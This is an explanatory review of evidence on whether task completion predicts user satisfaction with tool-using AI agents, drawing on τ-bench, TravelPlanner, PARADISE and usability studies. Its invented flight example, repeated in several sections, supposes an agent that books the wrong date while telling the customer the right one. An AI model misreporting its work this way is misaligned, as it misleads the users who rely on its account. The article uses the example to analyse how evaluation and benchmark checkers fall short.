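# Does task completion predict user satisfaction with tool-using AI agents?

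## Task completion, user satisfaction, and what it means for one to predict the other

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that talks with a user and uses software, such as a booking system, to act for that user. *A Desideratum for Conversational Agents* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these agents from chatbots, which mainly write replies, and from agents that use tools without holding a conversation. In its example, a customer wants affordable running shoes, and a shopping assistant searches the web, checks store policies for hidden fees, and adapts its suggestions to the customer's preference for durability. Customer service and travel planning are common settings for testing such agents.

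Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual score is task completion, which measures whether, or how far, the agent reached the outcome the benchmark defines as correct. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) describes it as the predominant measure of agent performance, but notes the complaint that it gives little insight into why agents fail. A program can often compute task completion without asking anyone's opinion. User satisfaction is a person's own judgment of how good the interaction was, and collecting it takes people, time and money. If task completion predicted satisfaction well, developers could skip much of that work. Whether it does is an empirical question that researchers have framed in several ways.

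### A flight change, from request to final reply

Suppose a customer has an economy ticket from New York to Seattle on May 20 and needs to fly on May 22 instead. The conversation that follows is invented, but it uses the rules and functions that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote for a simulated airline in *τ-bench*.

A customer writes that she has to move her flight. The agent must first obtain her user ID and reservation ID, so it asks for both. It then calls a function that returns the reservation's cabin, flights, passengers and payment. The cabin matters because the airline does not allow changes to basic economy flights. Other tickets can move to a new flight as long as the origin, destination and type of trip stay the same. The booking software does not enforce these rules, so an agent that ignores them can make a forbidden change.

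Her ticket is ordinary economy. The agent calls a second function to search for flights on May 22 and describes the results, and she picks one that leaves in the early afternoon. The agent explains the change and the price difference, asks which credit card or gift card to use, and waits for an explicit yes before calling the function that rewrites the reservation. This call is the only step that alters the airline's database. In its final reply, the agent tells her that she now flies on May 22 and what the change will cost. She has seen only the agent's messages, not the function calls or the records they returned.

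On a benchmark, a checker now decides pass or fail. The checker is an automatic procedure, and in τ-bench it passes the agent if the final database matches a stored answer and the replies contain any facts the customer needed. (TravelPlanner, a benchmark for writing itineraries, tests the finished plan against a list of constraints.) The database comparison comes out the same whether she had to answer four questions or fourteen. So the outcome and her opinion of the conversation can combine in four ways:

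| | Customer satisfied | Customer dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | The agent moves her to the right flight after a few clear questions. | The agent moves her to the right flight, but asks for the reservation ID three times and keeps listing flights she has already turned down. |
| Task failed | The agent books May 23, its reply says May 22, and she leaves content. | The agent cannot find her reservation and gives up. |

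She could also end up in the upper right cell if she held a basic economy ticket, because the agent would be right to deny the change. The stored answer for a policy refusal like this leaves her flights as they were, so the agent passes even though she still has a ticket for the wrong day.

The lower left cell holds conversations in which the user was satisfied but the task failed. Yao and colleagues print a retail conversation that probably belongs there. A simulated customer wants to exchange a desk lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter. The agent offers two lamps with adapters, one of medium and one of low brightness. The customer picks the medium one, which is as bright as the lamp being returned, confirms with thanks, and ends the conversation without complaint after the exchange goes through. Nobody collected a rating, so the customer's satisfaction is a guess based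 on the thanks. The mistake was also visible in the conversation, since the agent's summary listed both the old and new lamps as medium brightness. The May 23 booking is a worse case because nothing in the messages would reveal the error.

"Failed" here means failed according to the checker, and the checker can be wrong. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that a customer and an agent may settle on a valid solution that differs from the stored answer. Satisfied-but-failed conversations can therefore include both customers who don't know about an error and customers who got a valid solution.

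### Outcome, conduct and opinion

Interaction quality is how the agent behaved while working on the task: whether it understood the request, what it asked, how clear it was, how much effort it demanded of the customer and how honestly it reported results. It may explain why some customers are dissatisfied with completed tasks and others are satisfied with failed ones. But it describes the agent's conduct, not the customer's opinion, and a customer may or may not care about any given part of it.

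Zhou and colleagues surveyed people after each conversation, asking about success separately from interaction quality. The success question had five possible answers: no because of policy, no because the task failed, partially, yes, and fully with expectations exceeded. Six questions about interaction quality covered efficiency, the number of questions the agent asked, the effort of answering them, how human the agent seemed, the flow of the conversation, and whether the person would use the agent again. The success question measures whether the customer believes the task succeeded. That belief differs from task completion, which the checker determines, and from satisfaction, since a customer can agree that their flight was changed and still have disliked the interaction.

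*PIPA* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead scores the agent's conduct by stage, including whether its intermediate steps fit the request, how efficiently it called tools, whether the results it passed on matched what the user needed, and whether it followed policy. A language model assigns most of these scores by reading the conversation record. Customers never see some of what the scores cover. For example, a failed tool call uses company resources, but the customer may notice only a pause.

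### Who judges, and what they can see

Many studies collect satisfaction as a rating, often on a five- or seven-point scale. Counting "satisfied" users then requires a cut-off, which *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) sets at 5 out of 7. Ratings are also hard to compare between people, because one person's 4 may be another person's 6. A pairwise choice avoids this problem by presenting two conversations about the same request and asking which was better, sometimes with "no preference" as a third option. It only ranks the two conversations, so the winner may still be bad. Kim and colleagues tell raters that one acceptable reason for a choice is that neither agent gave satisfactory service but one at least tried to clarify the problem. A deployed product may simply offer a thumbs up and a thumbs down. Voting takes one tap, but users can skip it, so the votes may not represent everyone.

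Who judges the agent matters at least as much as the form of the question. A participant talks to the agent and then judges it. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customers in τ-bench tasks. They experienced the waiting and the repeated questions themselves, which counts in favor of their ratings. But they were acting out written instructions and did not actually need a flight, and their screen showed the agent's tool calls, which an ordinary customer would not see.

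Transcript raters judge a conversation that someone else, or a simulator, had with the agent. Bodhwani and colleagues gave 150 such conversations to three people who did not know which agent had produced them or whether the task had succeeded. Kim and colleagues showed their raters the user's goal next to each pair of transcripts, so an attentive rater could catch an error like the one with the desk lamp. A transcript rater is calmer than a participant and can reread the conversation, but has spent no effort on getting the flight changed and loses nothing if it goes wrong.

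Language models can fill either position. A user simulator is a language model that plays the user in a test conversation, and researchers can ask it for a rating afterwards. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, collects this rating twice, first when the agent delivers its result and again after the simulated user has checked the site. On failed tasks that required a change to a site, average satisfaction fell from 3.55 to 2.39 out of 5 between the two ratings, although the agent's work had not changed. Satisfaction also fell on tasks where the user had asked only for a draft and the agent had correctly stopped there, so the later rating is not necessarily more accurate.

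An LLM judge is a language model that scores a conversation in place of a person. Bodhwani and colleagues used two kinds. One read the full transcript, including the tool calls and the customer's goal, and scored the service as an operations supervisor would. The other played a shopper and rated how the conversation had felt, without seeing the tool calls or the task. Both scores can be called satisfaction, but the supervisor has evidence about the outcome that the shopper lacks. When two studies disagree about how closely satisfaction follows completion, a difference in what the raters saw is one of the first things to check for.

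### Three meanings of "predict"

A company that receives a thumbs up may want to know whether that customer's flight was really changed. This is a question at the conversation level, where researchers compare individual conversations to see whether the satisfied users are the ones whose tasks succeeded.

To judge whether satisfaction ratings carry information about task success, one needs the base rate of failure, which is the share of all conversations that fail. Suppose that 40 of 100 conversations fail and that users are satisfied with 50 of the 100. If 20 of those 50 failed, the failure rate among satisfied users is 40 percent, the same as the base rate, so the ratings carry no information about success. If only 5 of the 50 failed, the rate is 10 percent, and the ratings carry a good deal of information. In this second case, users were satisfied with 45 of the 60 completed conversations,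 or 75 percent, and with 5 of the 40 failed ones, or 12.5 percent. A study may report the share of satisfied users whose task failed or the share of successful users who were satisfied, and the two percentages are not interchangeable.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes the comparison in one number and needs no cut-off for "satisfied". It is the chance that a randomly chosen completed conversation has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two completed conversations have ratings of 5 and 3, and two failed ones have ratings of 4 and 2. The completed conversation has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A value of 1 means the ratings separate success from failure perfectly, 0.5 means they do no better than chance, and anything lower means the failed conversations tended to get higher ratings.

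A developer choosing between two agents needs to know whether people, on average, prefer the one with the higher completion rate. If they do, the completion rate can guide the choice even if completion and satisfaction don't match in some conversations. This is a question at the agent level, where each agent contributes one average for completion and one for satisfaction. For example, *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) compares the average share of task steps each voice model completed with its average satisfaction on a six-point scale.

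The usual statistic here is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. If four agents complete 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of their tasks and earn average ratings of 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5, the correlation is 1. Swapping the ratings of the middle two agents lowers it to 0.8, and reversing the order of all four ratings makes it −1. Some studies report a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values. Researchers also compute correlations across single conversations, so a correlation is hard to interpret without knowing whether the data points were agents or conversations. The correlation can be high across agents but low across conversations, because averaging removes much of the variation between individual conversations.

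A correlation at either level doesn't show that raising completion would raise satisfaction, because something else may affect both. Easy requests tend to succeed and also make for short, painless conversations. A stronger language model may both call tools more accurately and write more agreeable replies. In either case, completion and satisfaction would be correlated even if users paid no attention to whether the task was completed.

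To test whether completion affects satisfaction, researchers have to vary completion and hold everything else as steady as they can. Kim and colleagues looked for two agents with the same average across their stage-by-stage scores but different completion rates. Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately impaired a single model by limiting the length of its output or the number of steps, while keeping its instructions and tools the same. Such limits can stop a task before the decisive tool call, but they can also cut short a message the user sees, so they don't fully isolate the effect of completion. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compares coding-agent users' satisfaction when the researchers swapped the underlying model and when they changed how the agent planned. This kind of test is the closest to the decisions companies make. But a new model changes accuracy, speed and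 tone together, so a change in satisfaction doesn't by itself show which of them users were responding to.

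## What studies of earlier dialogue systems and software found

Researchers faced a version of this problem in the 1990s when they compared spoken dialogue systems, programs that took phone calls and looked up trains or read out email. Danieli and Gerbino tested two such systems for Italian train times. One checked what it had heard with yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?" The other included its guess in the next question and relied on the caller to object if it was wrong. The first system completed more requests, but its conversations were about twice as long. The results didn't show whether the extra success or the extra time mattered more.

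In *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed using rated conversations to estimate how much task success and various kinds of inconvenience each contribute to user satisfaction. Developers can then use these estimates to predict satisfaction without collecting more ratings. People who rank tool-using agents by completion rate alone also use task success in place of ratings, but they leave out the inconvenience.

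### How PARADISE works

The researcher first gives each caller a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano, and lists the information that the caller and the system must exchange. Here that means the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the departure time. After the call, the researcher compares the values that the two actually exchanged with the correct ones. The success score is the kappa statistic, which corrects for values that would come out right by chance:

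κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values the system got right, and P(E) is the share it would be expected to get right by chance. Kappa is 1 if every value is right and 0 if the system does no better than chance. In the paper's illustration, the cautious system gets 79.5 percent of the values right, and chance would give 7.9 percent, so its kappa is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079), or 0.78. The quicker system gets 59 percent right, for a kappa of 0.55. Correcting for chance makes it fairer to compare a system that must pick out one of four cities with one that must pick out one of four hundred.

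Costs are whatever a designer would want to keep low, such as elapsed time, the number of utterances, or the number of "repair" utterances that go into clearing up a misunderstanding. If the system mishears Torino as Trento and the caller corrects it, kappa doesn't suffer, but the repair counts as a cost. PARADISE combines success and costs as follows:

Performance = α·N(κ) − w₁·N(c₁) − w₂·N(c₂) − …

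Each c is a cost, and α and the w's are weights. N subtracts each measure's average and divides by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. This puts all the measures on one scale, so that seconds can be weighed against kappa. The weights come from multiple linear regression, which finds the weights that bring the formula as close as possible to users' ratings. The researcher then drops measures that don't help the prediction and fits the formula again.

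Walker and colleagues work through an example with invented data from 16 callers, eight for each system. The number of utterances drops out, partly because it rises and falls almost in step with the number of repairs. This leaves:

Performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs)

In these calls the cautious system has an average kappa of 0.83, 0.24 standard deviations above the average for all 16 calls. It also averages 27 repair utterances, 0.69 standard deviations above average. Its performance is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69, or −0.44. The quicker system has a lower kappa, 0.66, but only about 10 repairs, and it scores +0.44. Its callers also gave it a higher average rating, 3.5 against 2.0. So an agent that completes less can still please people more if repairs annoy them enough. Data from real callers would be needed to show whether they do.

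### What the fitted models found

The formula explains 92 percent of the variance in the invented ratings. Models of real conversations explained much less. The closest precedent for today's booking agents is a trial that DARPA, the research agency of the US military, sponsored in June 2000. Callers planned trips with nine systems from different laboratories, and Walker, Passonneau and Boland (2001), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*, analyzed 662 of the calls. Annotators recorded whether each caller ended up with the assigned itinerary, some other itinerary or none. Satisfaction was the sum of the answers to five survey questions, such as how easy the task was and whether the caller would use the system again.

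The best model from the standard measures explained 37 percent of the variance in user satisfaction, leaving most of it unexplained. Task completion was the strongest predictor, with a weight of 0.45, followed by speech recognition accuracy at 0.17 and call length at −0.15.

The model improved to 42 percent when the researchers added measures of what the system was doing at each point, such as asking about a return flight or quoting a price. Many of these showed how far the caller had got, since a system asks about the return flight only after it has settled the outward one. Walker and colleagues suggest that callers gave credit for progress. A caller who conveyed a whole travel plan but failed to get it booked should be more satisfied than one whom the system hung up on immediately, although a pass-or-fail checker would count both calls as failures.

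A second trial gave weaker evidence that completion predicts satisfaction. *DARPA Communicator Evaluation* (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002) covers 1,242 calls made to eight systems over six months in 2001. More than half were about trips the callers were really planning. This time the model explained only 27 percent of the variance in satisfaction, and call length had a weight of −0.44, against 0.32 for completion. The researchers attributed the poorer fit to more varied tasks and callers. They had also changed the measure of completion to draw on callers' own reports of whether they had finished, so its weight is not strictly comparable with the one from the first trial.

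Evidence is mixed on whether a developer can fit the formula once and reuse it. Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000) reported that their models generalized well across two systems. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports much better predictions for a train-timetable system than for one that handled voice dialing and messages. Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, got different formulas from two versions of the same weather service. In both experiments, with 76 and 68 users, a hidden person interpreted the users' speech. The strongest predictor of dissatisfaction in the first experiment was how often the service had no data to offer, and in the second it was how often the service stopped to check something. The two formulas for overall satisfaction had no predictor in common. They explained 44 and 18 percent of the variance, which rose to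 58 and 26 percent after the researchers removed about a tenth of the data as outliers.

Average kappa in those experiments was 0.94 and 0.98, so nearly every conversation succeeded. When success varies so little, it can't explain much of the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users, however much they care about it. The same would be true of a very reliable booking agent.

The satisfaction ratings are another weakness. The original PARADISE survey asked whether the system understood the user, whether the right message was easy to find, and about pace and future use. Hone and Graham objected, as Hajdinjak and Mihelič report, that nobody had shown these questions to measure a single thing, so adding up the scores might be meaningless. Some of the questions also come close to asking whether the task went well, which builds a link with task success into the satisfaction score.

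*PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, 2011) applied the method to conversations between librarians and patrons. Task success and dialogue costs alone again predicted satisfaction poorly, so clumsy machines can't be the only reason these measures leave part of satisfaction unexplained. Including overlapping speech during chat unrelated to the task improved the predictions somewhat, presumably because it reflected rapport.

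### Why usability studies disagree

Researchers who test ordinary software have also argued over whether task completion predicts satisfaction. They distinguish effectiveness (whether users get the right result), efficiency (the time and effort it takes) and satisfaction. Nielsen and Levy found that users preferred the interface they performed better with in about three quarters of 57 studies. Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) found no correlation among the three aspects in data from one experiment and recommended measuring each separately.

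To get beyond single experiments, Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, asked the authors of 386 papers for their raw data and could use 73 of the data sets. In the 39 that covered both effectiveness and satisfaction, the average correlation was 0.16. Two years later, Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, pooled 90 usability tests with 2,286 users and reported an average correlation of 0.51 between completing a task and being satisfied with it. The details behind the two averages account for much of the gap:

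| Source | One data point | When users gave ratings | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauro and Lewis | One user's attempt at one task | After each task | 0.42 |
| Sauro and Lewis | One task, averaged over users | After each task | 0.68 |
| Sauro and Lewis | One user, averaged over tasks | After each task | 0.42 |
| Sauro and Lewis | One user, averaged over tasks | At the end of the test | 0.24 |
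| Hornbæk and Law | The least averaged data available | Usually once or twice per user | 0.16 |

The third and fourth rows average the data in the same way, but the correlation falls from 0.42 to 0.24 when users give the rating at the end of the test rather than straight after a task. A question asked straight after a task is mostly about the task, but Sauro and Lewis suspect that answers to a general question, such as whether people would like to use a system frequently, also reflect the brand and past experience with the product.

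Task completion and satisfaction also correlate more strongly when results are averaged for each task (0.68) than across single attempts (0.42), probably in part because many people both fail and dislike a hard task.

The studies also measured different things. Nearly all of Sauro and Lewis's data sets recorded completion, mostly for office tasks with a clear end, such as submitting an expense report. Only 15 of Hornbæk and Law's studies recorded completion, while 35 counted errors, and their tasks ranged from clicking on targets to writing privacy rules. The 0.42 correlation is therefore more relevant to a chatbot that changes flights, where the outcome is checked and users rate each conversation, but it is only moderate and leaves many exceptions.

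How much completion matters also depends on the request. According to *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, completion is very important when someone asks an assistant to make a phone call, but the user's effort is key when someone is planning a night out. Effort can also matter more than completion in business software. Across 68 tasks, *Predicting Post-Task User Satisfaction With Weibull Analysis of Task Completion Times* estimated that users' thinking time contributed about twice as much to predicting satisfaction as the completion rate did.

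### Actual success and the user's belief in it

These studies offer little evidence on whether users' belief that a task succeeded predicts satisfaction better than actual success does, though one might expect it to, since users can react only to the success or failure they know about. Hajdinjak and Mihelič recorded both kappa, a measure of actual success, and whether users thought they had completed the first task. In their first experiment, belief was significantly related to satisfaction but dropped out of the final formula, and kappa never entered it. In the second, the formula included kappa but not belief. Neither experiment compares the two measures fairly, because kappa hardly varied. A person also did the listening, so kappa mainly captured that person's typing errors.

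Usability studies show that how well users think they did can differ from how well they actually did. Hornbæk and Law found six studies that measured both. The correlation averaged 0.22, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and ranged from −0.23 to 0.80. Sauro and Lewis point out that participants may be unaware of errors in the final result, which would weaken any link between those errors and satisfaction.

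Users of ordinary software also sometimes fail a task and still rate it highly. MeasuringU's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?* draws on 19,576 attempts at 677 tasks and reports that 14 percent of the users who failed gave the experience the highest possible score. This figure doesn't show what share of top ratings came from users who failed. Some of the users who failed and gave top ratings may have known they had failed but blamed themselves rather than the software.

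### Rating each turn or the whole conversation

A designer can't tell from a single rating at the end of a call where the call went wrong. Bell Labs, which had entered a system in the 2001 DARPA trial, had this problem when it studied the effects of task completion, so it ran a second study. *Spoken Dialogue Evaluation for the Bell Labs Communicator System* (2002) reports that untrained raters in this study judged the system's responses one turn at a time. In another experiment, described in the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, the users themselves entered a score from 1 to 5 on a number pad after each turn. Such scores can help detect a failing conversation in time to rescue it, but entering them interrupts the user.

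Later work collected both kinds of judgment on the same conversations. For *Understanding User Satisfaction With Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, annotators read recommendation conversations from the ReDial dataset. They judged single turns and whole dialogues on six aspects: relevance, interestingness, understanding, task completion, efficiency and how far the conversation aroused interest. Because task completion here is an annotator's opinion, it can't serve as an independent check on satisfaction the way a database comparison can.

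Users' satisfaction with individual tasks can differ from their satisfaction with the whole system. In Sauro and Lewis's data, satisfaction after individual tasks correlated closely with satisfaction at the end of the test, at 0.64, but one bad episode or the final task may still affect the overall rating. For example, someone who picks a flight without trouble but spends the last five minutes repeating a card number may mostly remember those five minutes.

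### What carries over to agents that use tools

PARADISE's basic approach needs little change for a modern agent. A researcher can collect ratings, take completion from the checker, count questions and delays in the logs, and estimate the weight of each. Few people now use the original framework this way. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes it as mostly a reference point for newer methods, though AURA, a framework for evaluating planning agents built on language models, borrows its taxonomy. The old weights may not carry over to modern agents. Walker and colleagues warned against applying a formula from one task or system to another, and much of what annoyed callers in 2000 was bad speech recognition. Hajdinjak and Mihelič argue that recognition errors had such a strong effect that they hid the influence of everything else. An agent that reads typed messages doesn't mishear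 them, so other irritations may now matter more.

Kappa transfers less well to tool-using agents because it measures whether two parties exchanged the right information. Even when Walker and colleagues extended their train example to seat reservations, they did so by adding "reserve" or "purchase" to what the system had to learn from the caller. If a user asks for May 22 and the agent books May 23 but reports May 22, every value in the conversation is right, so kappa would be 1 although the task has failed.

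The usability correlations call for similar caution, because those users carried out the steps themselves and often saw the result, whereas a tool-using agent works out of sight and then tells the user what it did. If the agent's account is wrong, the user is less likely to notice, so satisfaction should follow completion less closely than it did for expense reports. This reason to expect a weaker link doesn't apply if the agent admits that it couldn't find the reservation. The DARPA trials have no clear counterpart to policy refusals, which a checker counts as completed tasks, because the assigned task was always to arrange a trip.

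## How customer-service and travel benchmarks decide pass or fail

τ-bench, for customer service, and TravelPlanner, for itineraries, both reduce an agent's work to pass or fail. Neither asks anyone for an opinion, so what a pass reveals about the customer depends entirely on the scoring rule.

### One airline task in τ-bench

Every τ-bench task starts with an instruction that only the user simulator can read. In one airline task, the simulator plays Daiki Lee, who wants to change a flight but won't pay more than $100 to do it. If the change would cost more, Lee wants a new basic economy ticket from New York to Detroit, paid first from a gift card and then from a credit card. The agent has to learn all this through conversation.

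The agent has a policy document and a dozen tools, half of which only read the airline's database and half of which can alter it. The policy limits what the agent may do for Lee. For example, one booking can use at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards.

The benchmark also stores the database changes that a correct agent would make. After the conversation, the checker compares the agent's final database with the one these changes produce. For Lee, the only stored change is a booking for one basic economy seat on a particular flight on May 17, with no bags or insurance, paid for with $51 from the gift card and $3 from the credit card. An agent that books the right seat but charges all $54 to the credit card fails.

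Some tasks have a second test, which checks whether the agent gave the customer information they needed, such as the size of a refund. The checker searches the agent's messages for the expected text, which shows that the figure appeared, but not that the customer could follow the explanation.

This answer for Lee's task is a correction from *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed every task in the benchmark. The original stored answer contained no booking, so an agent that bought Lee the ticket failed and an agent that did nothing passed.

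### Repeated attempts and pass^k

An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, because language models vary their output from run to run. τ-bench therefore runs each task several times and reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent passes a task c times in n attempts, then

pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

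where C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of c. Suppose an agent passes a task in six of eight attempts. Its pass^1 on that task is 6/8, or 75 percent. For pass^4, there are 15 ways to pick four attempts from the six passes and 70 ways to pick four from all eight attempts, so the result is 15/70, or 21 percent.

pass^k can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. A second agent might pass one task in all eight attempts and another in only four. Its pass^1 over the two tasks is also 75 percent, but its pass^4 is 51 percent because it always passes the first task. A company that handles the same request thousands of times would want to know this. But pass^k only measures how consistently an agent passes the same outcome check, so a high value means that customers can count on the result but doesn't show whether they like the service.

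### When the customer also has to act

The simulated customers in τ-bench can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers can also operate their phones. A typical customer has lost mobile data. The agent can switch on roaming in the company's records, but it has to talk the customer through changing the settings on the phone. The user simulator has 30 tools for operating a mock phone, including one that toggles airplane mode.

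A program builds τ²-bench's telecom tasks from small functions. One creates a fault, such as turning airplane mode on, another repairs it, and a third, called an assertion, tests whether the phone now works. Combining these functions gives 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. τ²-bench can also grade tasks by comparing databases, checking for required information, matching the agent's actions against expected ones, or testing a plain-language statement about the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue," but it grades the telecom tasks only with assertions.

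The agent can pass by any route that gets the customer's connection working, and doesn't have to reproduce one stored solution. The customer can also tell whether the phone works, whereas an airline passenger can't inspect the reservation database. Satisfaction therefore probably follows completion more closely in these tasks than in the airline tasks.

In telecom, an agent can also fail because it gives confusing instructions, but only if they keep the simulated customer from making the right change. When Barres and colleagues also let a model control the phone, so it had no customer to guide, its pass rate was around 20 percent higher.

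The simulator causes some failures. Barres and colleagues found simulator errors in 40 percent of the retail conversations they checked, and critical errors in 12 percent. In telecom, where the mock phone limits what the simulator can do, they found errors in 16 percent and critical errors in 6 percent.

### How TravelPlanner scores an itinerary

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on planning trips of three, five or seven days. The traveler states every requirement at the start and never replies. The agent searches about four million records of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes a day-by-day plan. A language model extracts the bookings and visits from the plan so that scripts can check them.

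The delivery rate is the share of requests for which the agent produces any plan within 30 steps. The scripts test each plan against eight commonsense constraints, which a traveler would expect it to meet without asking. For instance, the plan must not repeat a restaurant or send the traveler to a place that isn't in the database. Hard constraints are the traveler's stated requirements for budget, room type, house rules such as "no pets", cuisine and means of transport.

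Xie and colleagues summarize the constraints in two ways:

Micro pass rate = constraints passed ÷ all constraints that applied

Macro pass rate = plans that passed every constraint ÷ all plans

If one plan meets all ten of its constraints and another meets five of ten, the micro rate is 75 percent and the macro rate is 50 percent. The final pass rate, the headline score, is the strictest measure. It is the share of requests for which the plan meets every commonsense constraint and every hard constraint. An agent that met each of ten constraints 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would have a final pass rate of 35 percent.

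Early agents were far below that. These are results from 2024 on the 1,000 test requests, in percent:

| System | Delivered a plan | Commonsense constraints met (micro) | Hard constraints met (micro) | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, a fixed procedure that minimizes cost | 100 | 72.0 | 52.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 93.1 | 63.3 | 10.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 91.8 | 57.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
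| Gemini Pro | 39.1 | 24.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.0 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mistral-7B have the same final pass rate, even though GPT-3.5-Turbo delivered a plan for nine in ten travelers and Mistral-7B for one in fourteen. A traveler can fix a plan that repeats a restaurant, so a plan with that flaw is more useful than no plan. Because the final pass rate barely varies across these five systems, it could hardly have correlated with travelers' ratings if travelers had rated them.

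The partial scores don't measure satisfaction either. Greedy search, which builds trips to minimize cost, scores best on them, but nobody asked travelers whether they would enjoy those trips.

### Where scores stand in late 2026

Agents' scores on TravelPlanner are no longer clustered near zero. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best result rose from 0.6 percent to 20.6 percent when researchers had outside programs check each draft plan and return it for repair. In 2024, another team reached 97 percent by pairing a language model with a solver, a program that searches systematically for a plan that satisfies all the stated rules.

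Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports that the best models now routinely pass more than 80 percent of tasks on the first try in the benchmark's airline, retail and telecom domains. A Stanford benchmark database lists tau2-bench as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the strongest models well. Results still differ by domain. In a run by Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of tests, the older model GPT-5 passed 94 percent of telecom tasks but only 58 percent of airline tasks.

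Newer domains are harder. Sierra (2026), in *τ³-Bench*, added a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. In March 2026, the best model passed 25.5 percent of those tasks on the first try and scored 9.3 percent on pass^4. Barres reported that the best first-try score had reached 37.4 percent by May. In September, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ^τ-Bench*, asked coding agents to build a complete customer-service agent from a client's records, and the best of them passed 23.9 percent of the simulated conversations.

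High scores cause the same problem as the near-zero scores on TravelPlanner, because completion again varies little among leading agents. Mistakes in the stored answers also account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

### Passing by refusing

Policy refusals, in which the agent passes but the customer doesn't get what they came for, are common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6 percent of its retail tasks are impossible by design, and that the correct outcome for these tasks is an unchanged database. The paper also tested an agent that returns empty replies. It passed all of the impossible tasks and scored 38 percent on the airline tasks overall, compared with 35 percent for an agent built on GPT-4o. It would also have a perfect pass^k on each impossible task,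 since it does nothing every time.

τ²-bench still has this problem. *Veritas* (2026) identifies 24 airline tasks whose reference solution never changes the database, and reports that the checker cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing. A polite explanation with a useful alternative, a curt refusal and silence all receive the same score, although customers would surely react differently.

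Refusals weaken the link between completion and satisfaction even when an agent completes every task. Suppose an agent passes every airline task, and 90 percent of customers are satisfied when it grants a request but only 30 percent when it correctly refuses. With refusals in 38 percent of conversations, 67 percent of its customers would be satisfied. Reporting results separately for tasks that require a refusal and tasks that don't would show the cause of this gap. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), which presents a travel benchmark built from real requests, similarly puts unsolvable requests in a separate category.

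### Wrong answers and other valid answers

Other errors come from the stored answers. In one airline task, a customer complains about a delayed flight, and the original answer has the agent issue a $150 certificate. The policy allows a certificate only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, which this customer doesn't want to do, so an agent had to break the rules to pass. The customer would presumably have been happier with the $150, so the wrong answer probably matched the customer's opinion better than the corrected one.

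In other tasks, the stored answer is only one of the acceptable answers. One booking task allowed either no checked bags or three free ones, but the original checker accepted only the first. Vague instructions cause the same problem. A simulated customer may ask to pay with "the credit card" when two are on file, and the checker accepts only one. Cuadron and colleagues judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions too vague. They estimated that faults in the benchmark limited the attainable score to about 70 percent in the airline domain and 92 percent in retail.

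They corrected the answers, filled in the instructions and tested three models on both versions, averaging three runs. The results, in percent:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first in the airline domain after the test was corrected. Its last place may have been partly chance, because the original gaps were small for a test with 50 tasks, but its 20-point lead over Qwen3 on the corrected version is harder to attribute to chance. Anyone who had compared customers' ratings with the original airline scores could have wrongly concluded that people preferred agents that complete fewer tasks, because the test's answers contained errors.

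A Princeton leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, deals with the same faults by dropping 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and its best agent passes 83.1 percent of the rest. Sierra instead adopted corrections from outside audits in τ³-bench. Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation software, counts more than 75 corrections and points out that the original 2024 tasks remain online without them, so a published score means little unless the version of the tasks is known.

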